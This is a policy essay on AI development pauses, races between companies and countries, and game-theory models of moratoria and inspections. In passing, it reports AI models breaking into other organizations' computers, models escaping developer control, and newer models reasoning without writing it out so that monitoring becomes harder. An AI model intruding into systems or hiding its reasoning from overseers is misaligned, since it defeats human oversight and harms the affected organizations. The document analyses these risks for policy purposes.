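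Amodei's programme makes sense only if the danger depends on how carefully people build AI. He rejects the idea that building it carries a fixed chance of disaster, which is roughly the assumption in Jones's Russian roulette model. He thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that safe AI was impossible. He also warns that a single company that took less care than the others could put the public at risk. The same is true of a single country, so the export controls and security measures he proposes would have to hold China back for as long as American companies were moving slowly.

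In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to go public when its chief executive proposed slowing it down.

### Anthropic's draft bill

A bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress gave critics more reason for suspicion. Politico published the confidential draft on October 16. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent and involved more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. The Commerce Department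 would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

Safety advocates preferred the FRONTIER Act to Anthropic's draft bill. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the act in July with support from both parties. Both bills require independent evaluators, but Anthropic's would let evaluators certify themselves. The lawyer Charlie Bullock, quoted in Hashim (2026), *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, predicts that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

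Under the draft, the court would also have to consider how blocking a model would harm its developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complained that the court would not have to consider the harm from leaving the model available. Since the draft would also stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model over catastrophic risk, Calvin thought it would probably make dangerous models harder to restrict than they are now. Hashim does think the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on models that escape control.

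Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft put the company's earlier proposals into legal language and left out some things the company ultimately wanted, partly because the ideas about pacing were too new. He promised to rewrite the section on state laws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, was not satisfied, because people normally assume that a company circulating a bill is asking for what is in it.

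The requirement that a danger be imminent could be the bill's most serious weakness on existential risk. A 2% chance that a model would kill everyone amounts to about 160 million expected deaths, but a court might well decide that such a catastrophe was neither foreseeable nor imminent. Amodei's November principles are closer to what the critics wanted because they include licensed evaluators and let the government block a model through an administrative process.

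### Building it first

The investor Marc Andreessen wants governments to do very little, and he sets no condition under which AI development should slow down. His *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) names existential risk and the precautionary principle among the ideas he considers enemies of progress, and argues that slowing AI will lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. His essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, from the same year, argues that companies should be free to build AI as fast as they can, and that governments should work with them to defend against its misuse.

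The argument about lost lives does not support such an absolute position. About 0.76 percent of people now die each year. Even if AI would prevent every death as soon as it arrived, delaying it by a year would prevent more deaths than it would cause if the delay lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.76 percentage points. Andreessen therefore has to assume that the danger is very small or that extra time would hardly reduce it.

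Trammell and Aschenbrenner's growth model does not support him either. Its planner develops technology quickly but restricts its use more and more severely. Applied to AI, that would mean building powerful systems while strictly limiting what anyone could do with them. Even this goes further than the model justifies, because its basic result does not apply to speeding up AI alone.

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Aschenbrenner proposed a much larger role for governments than Andreessen did. He expected superintelligence to decide the balance of power between the United States and China. He wanted American companies to protect their research from theft and to build their data centers in the United States or allied countries. He expected the U.S. government to take over the effort eventually. Once the United States was clearly ahead, he thought, it could offer other countries a share of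 the benefits if they agreed not to build superintelligence themselves.

In his plan, speed is partly a way to make time for caution. A country two years ahead can use some of that time for safety, while one two months ahead has no margin. Suppose the risk is 20% and safety research removes a quarter of the remaining risk each year. Using a two-month lead for that research would lower the risk only to about 19%, but using a two-year lead would lower it to about 11%. This advantage depends on the leader actually slowing down and no rival stealing its work.

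Racing for the lead could also cancel out the benefit of having it. If the race raised the initial risk from 20% to 35%, say, because developers skipped tests, spending the whole two years on safety would only bring it back to about 20%. Barnett and Scher, who consider the strategy extremely dangerous, add that the United States would have to avoid sabotage and war along the way, keep control of rapidly improving AI, and then turn its technical lead into stable international control.

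The plan does not follow from the growth model either, although Aschenbrenner helped to create both. The model has a single planner who weighs the danger to everyone, whereas each government in a race also fears losing to its rival. And much of the danger is transition risk, which moving faster does not reduce.

Supporters of a halt and supporters of a lead agree on some first steps. Barnett and Scher note that either plan would benefit from work to stop the spread of AI technology and to measure what other countries' systems can do.

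### What governments and companies have done

As of early December 2026, no major government has banned superintelligence or limited how fast companies may develop AI. California, New York and Illinois have passed transparency laws, under which developers disclose their safety procedures and tests and report critical incidents. The European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks since August 2025. The US Congress has not passed a comparable law.

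The federal government has relied mainly on voluntary commitments. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by company boards. President Trump called it "morally binding". David Sacks, his AI adviser, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who signed it, called it only "a start". The accord mentions possible future laws, but *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) confirms that it is voluntary.

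Some companies have held back on their own. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had decided to shelve a model after alignment tests. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would put off selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", according to Basu. But on September 29, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed safety warnings from staff months before the company's models started breaking into other organizations' computers.

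Stanton reports that Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a model before using it for research on stronger ones. It has also put off training its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment work. Even at the fastest rate in Bostrom's example, 70% a year, researchers would remove only about 4.5% of the remaining risk in those 14 days. The two-month delay is more substantial, but it was voluntary, and Anthropic could choose differently next time.

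Congress may soon try to require some of these practices. Democrats will control both chambers from January, and a spokesperson for Chuck Schumer, their leader in the Senate, said AI would be a top priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs whom Stanton interviewed, expects the Trump administration to veto any such law. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy, thinks Republicans may be willing to cooperate because they have seen the consequences of inaction.

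The main new step between governments is a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which the United States and China agreed in September to set up. Amodei welcomed it, but it does not require either country to slow down.

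## Would a pause hold, and would the time be used well?

The United States and China could both prefer a pause to a race and still end up racing. Gan (2026) illustrates this in *Agreements Have a Clock* with two countries that each choose whether to pause AI development or keep advancing. In each cell of the table, the first number is country 1's payoff and the second is country 2's.

| | Country 2 pauses | Country 2 advances |
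|---|---|---|
| Country 1 pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| Country 1 advances | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

Gan chose the inputs for illustration. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and strategic control is worth another 4. The countries share control equally unless one gets ahead unopposed. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both pause, each country's payoff is therefore 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5.

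Country 1 does better by advancing, whatever country 2 does. It gets a payoff of 3.2 instead of 2.5 if country 2 pauses, and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if country 2 advances. Country 2 faces the same choice, so both advance and each gets 1.0. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to pause does not solve it, because each country gains by breaking the promise.

Not every race works this way. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organization RAND, models two countries that each choose between a careful pace and an accelerated one. Suppose that being first to build AI as capable as people is worth 10, being second is worth 2, and accelerating against a careful rival raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 75%. Accelerating is then worth an extra 0.25 × (10 − 2) = 2. But if either country accelerates,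 the added danger lowers the payoff for both.

If that cost is below 2, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is above 2, neither wants to accelerate while the other is careful, but each still wants to accelerate if the other does. Each country's choice then depends on how much it trusts the other. At a cost of 3, a country should be careful only if it is more than two thirds sure that its rival will be too. At a cost of 10, being 20% sure is enough. Inspections can therefore help even when both countries want to be careful, because they give each a reason to trust the other.

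Countries can also threaten to retaliate. Suppose the harm from the added danger is 1, so that a single choice would be a prisoner's dilemma, but the countries choose again each round until the technology arrives. If one cheats, both accelerate from then on. Leaving aside profits along the way, a country that cheats gains 1 if the technology arrives in that round and loses 1 if it arrives later. The threat works only while the chance of arrival in each round is below half. An agreement is hardest to keep when the technology is close, which is when Bostrom thinks a pause would do the most good.

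### When self-interest favors a moratorium

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) disputes the common criticism that a moratorium is against each country's interest. Two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban. In the paper's model, winning the race safely is worth 1, and losing safely is worth 0 if the winner takes everything. Losing control of superintelligence is a loss of C for both countries, and C can be much larger than 1.

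A country that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control. In the version where countries are fairly sure how to build superintelligence, racing against an equal rival that pauses raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 82%. Racing is then worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C) and pausing is worth 0.5, so racing is the better choice if C is below about 1.6. The next table, calculated from the paper's formulas, shows what happens at different values of C when one country is ahead.

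| Leader's chance of winning if both act alike | Both race | Both pause only if they trust each other | Leader pauses, follower races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (equal rivals) | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 75% | below 2.9 | 2.9 to 3.9 | never | above 3.9 |
| 90% | below 1.0 | never | 1.0 to 3.7 | above 3.7 |

A government that thinks defeat by its rival would be almost as bad as extinction will race. Equally matched rivals are sure to pause only if each thinks the gap between defeat and catastrophe is about nine times the gap between victory and defeat. A country far ahead needs less persuading, since it can pause and still expect to win. A country far behind may see the leader's pause as its only chance to win.

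Countries' beliefs about the prize matter as much as their beliefs about the danger. If the loser still gets 30% of the value of winning, equal rivals can sustain a pause once C exceeds 0.8 instead of 1.6. If racing carries a 5% risk instead of 15%, C has to exceed 2.9, even though racers in the model then gain less speed. Doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence also favors a pause, because a sprint is then less likely to win.

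Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control, citing expert warnings, opinion polls and new national safety institutes. In a more recent Pew survey from February 2026, cited in the LessWrong post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. But these are weak measures of C, which depends on how the people in charge compare catastrophe with defeat, because a government can set up a safety institute and still consider defeat intolerable.

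The model may also make pausing look better than it is, because it assumes that the extra time solves the safety problem. In the model, a country that pauses can still win, and if it does, its superintelligence is perfectly safe.

### Competition between companies

Companies face a similar problem within each country. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, each company divides limited resources between speed and safety. When more companies share the same total resources, the industry puts more of them into speed. AI as capable as people then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a disaster.

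Once enough companies are competing, they keep racing even though each expects the technology to do it more harm than good. A company that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe caused by a competitor. Suppose a company would lose 100 in a catastrophe, and its competitors' race has a 30% chance of causing one. Staying out is worth −30. If joining raises the risk to 32% but gives the company a one-in-five chance of a prize worth 50, provided there is no catastrophe, joining is worth about −25, so the company joins, though it would prefer that nobody raced. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the authors work, this helps explain why AI executives warn about the technology while building it quickly and asking for regulation.

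The same research suggests that governments could help by limiting the number of companies and giving those that remain more resources, because in a small market a richer company can spend more on both safety and speed. It also suggests that a publicly funded project that put safety first could make private companies more cautious.

If one company can convincingly commit to a slower, safer approach, its competitors should slow down too. This is more hopeful than the last row of the table above, where the follower races because the leader has paused. The difference matters for Anthropic's voluntary delays, because a company that can cancel a delay whenever a competitor catches up has not made the kind of commitment that slows competitors in the model.

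### Can a leader pause without losing its lead?

Gan's two models give dates for a pause, but these are model outputs rather than forecasts. Nobody has measured most of the quantities involved, so the models rely on the AI Futures Project's judgments and Gan's own assumptions.

Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* covers the period between AI that can do all of a company's software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at virtually every mental task. The available computing power doubles every six months. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and carries an estimated 75% chance of catastrophe. Surveys of AI researchers have found much lower median estimates of the danger from AI, between 5 and 10%.

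A regulator promises that the combined hazard from three leading companies will never exceed about 0.05 a month, which is just under a 5% chance of catastrophe each month. It also promises that no stage of development will arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival could catch up with a halted leader in about a year.

Without any safety research, the final model's hazard would be about 57 times the limit, even after training had finished. Researchers would have to halve it almost six times. If the company used all its computing power for safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, so the work would take at least 17 months. The deadline allows 30 months (the original 18 plus 12), so the two promises are compatible in principle. But if safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can satisfy both.

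One policy works if research is at least 69% as productive as Gan assumes. The company spends the first year entirely on safety. By then it has four times as much computing power, so it can repeat the original 18 months of development with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety. Even at that minimum productivity, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8%. However, customers get no service for 30 months. If research is as productive as Gan assumes, a version with 7.5 months of preparation keeps both promises, and customers lose only about 4% of the value they would have received over five years.

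A more ordinary pause would have to last longer than the lead allows. Suppose the company stops improving its models, moves that computing power to safety and keeps serving its customers. After the pause, it goes back to spending 5% of its computing power on safety. Suppose also that better models make safety research up to three times as productive, but half of what researchers learn at the start no longer applies to the final models. A pause that began immediately would then have to last 35.5 months to keep the hazard below the limit, but the lead allows only 12. Even if productivity stayed constant and early knowledge kept all its value, the pause would have to last about 17 months.

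With a limit three times as high, a 12-month pause could work, but only if it began between months 13.5 and 15.8. Research done during an earlier pause would protect the final models too little, and a later pause would begin after the hazard had passed the limit. But hardly anyone would call that limit safe, since it allows a 14% chance of catastrophe every month.

Gan's first model represents the rival only by a deadline. The second includes the danger from the rival's own AI, and in that model a limit on the leader alone can do harm. In one simulation, the leader slows down just enough to stay below a monthly limit. If the rival is ignored, the chance that the leader's AI causes a catastrophe falls from 75% to 65%. But with the rival racing, the worldwide chance of catastrophe rises from 80% to 97%, because the rival draws close with a system that is just as capable and less safe.

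### How long could two countries keep an agreement?

If both countries pause, neither gains on the other. In the second model, a 24-month joint pause with continued safety research cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 7%. This assumes that the first country to finish development also ends the danger from the other country's AI. If it does not, the chance of catastrophe with the pause is 79%.

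The model's main example uses the payoffs in the first table of this section. The follower starts six months behind but would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped, because at first about four fifths of its progress comes from the leader's ideas, and it has less to learn from them as the gap closes. The two countries agree to pause for 36 months and pay for inspections. If inspectors catch a cheater before it overtakes the other country, the other country resumes development and both get the payoff from a race.

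The inspections do not have to be very reliable. A cheater gets a payoff of 1.0 if caught in time and 3.2 if not. With a 32% chance of being caught in time, cheating is worth 2.5 on average, the same as complying. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret project that starts later needs less time to pull ahead. Inspectors then have to find it faster, which costs more.

| Months into the pause | Months a secret project needs to catch up | Cost of inspections to each country | Value of the agreement after that cost |
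|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0 to each country, so after month 18.9 the agreement is worth less than racing. Inspectors could still deter cheating, but neither country would want to pay them enough to do it. The date is very sensitive to the assumptions:

- Halving the cost of inspections extends the agreement to at least month 31.8, but doubling the cost prevents it from starting.
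- If both countries must do the same amount of safety research, and inspectors can verify this, the agreement lasts until month 25.5.
- If a country needs two months to restart its own program after discovering a violation, the agreement lasts only until month 10.9.
- If the follower has as much computing power as the leader, it can catch up in 4.4 months, and an agreement at the original inspection cost never starts.

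More danger does not always make an agreement easier. In the first table, a race has a 40% chance of catastrophe. When Gan instead uses the model's own figure of 80%, a leader that caught the follower cheating would rather keep waiting than join a race that dangerous. Its threat to resume is therefore not credible until safety research has made a race less dangerous, so the agreement works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If full-speed development carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, the countries gain so little from pausing that they stop wanting to pay for inspections almost immediately.

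The model may also make cheating look more tempting than it is, because it counts overtaking the paused leader as a strategic victory. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader, but the leader resumes on schedule and still reaches the most advanced AI first. If only finishing first mattered, the follower would gain nothing by cheating.

The AI Futures Project's Plan A calls for the United States and China to pause from 2035 to 2040, and Barnett and Scher think a halt could last for decades. Under Gan's assumptions, agreements that long would need much cheaper inspections or a limit on the growth of computing power.

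### Does more time mean less danger?

In Gan's first model, the usual amount of safety research removes 8.3% of the remaining danger each month, or about 64% a year. Gan chose this rate to match the AI Futures Project's guess that strict regulation would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. At the 10% a year that Bostrom often uses in his examples, research would be about a tenth as productive as Gan assumes, and the regulator could not keep both of its promises under any policy.

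The result also depends on how companies use the computing power that a pause frees up. In Gan's model, researchers learn more than four times as fast when this power goes to safety research as when all computing power goes to serving customers. Companies have a commercial reason to serve customers instead, so an agreement that only stops the training of stronger models could waste much of the time it gains.

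Recent evidence on the pace of safety research is mixed, but some practical work has gone faster than planned. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its own safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all participants in its public bug bounty combined. It expected to need until January 2027 and had only "moderate confidence" of succeeding. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it reached the goal on October 6 with an automated system. But the company set and judged the goal itself, and the goal concerns people misusing AI, not AI escaping human control.

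Understanding how AI models work has proved harder. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to fully explain the mechanisms inside its models. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says the team now gives more weight to work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, which Smith and colleagues describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

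Urgency partly explains these changes. Lindsey says that Anthropic needs to investigate misbehavior by its current models, and that reading a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. So researchers can make progress and still fall behind, because the models they study keep changing.

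This is a good argument for a pause, because the models would stop changing while researchers caught up. A pause might also make slower, more ambitious research worthwhile again. But neither team's experience shows that a few more years would be enough. The evidence is stronger for a pause of a year or two for practical safety work than for the claim that a longer one would solve the problem.

A long pause also lets computing power accumulate. If it kept doubling every six months, companies would have about a thousand times as much after five years. In Gan's first model, research speed grows with the square root of computing power, so research would be 32 times as fast. If companies then resumed at full speed, the 18 months of development would take about 11 months after a one-year pause, under four months after a three-year pause, and about one month after a five-year pause.

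Faster development after a pause can reduce risk. In Gan's model, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by almost five percentage points even if researchers learn nothing, because the company later spends less time with each dangerous model. This result assumes that transition risk does not depend on speed, which seems unlikely if development takes a single month, because there would be almost no time to find a fault in one model before building the next.

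Companies could avoid the sudden jump by returning to the old pace. After a five-year pause, they would have to use only about 0.05% of their computing power to improve their models, even though any company that used more would get far ahead of those that kept to the limit. The rules would therefore have to continue after the pause, when the temptation to break them would be greatest. Limiting the number of chips from the beginning, as Yudkowsky and Soares propose, would prevent much of the build-up of computing power. It would also give inspectors more time to catch a secret project, because in Gan's model the time a follower needs to catch up shrinks only as its computing power grows.
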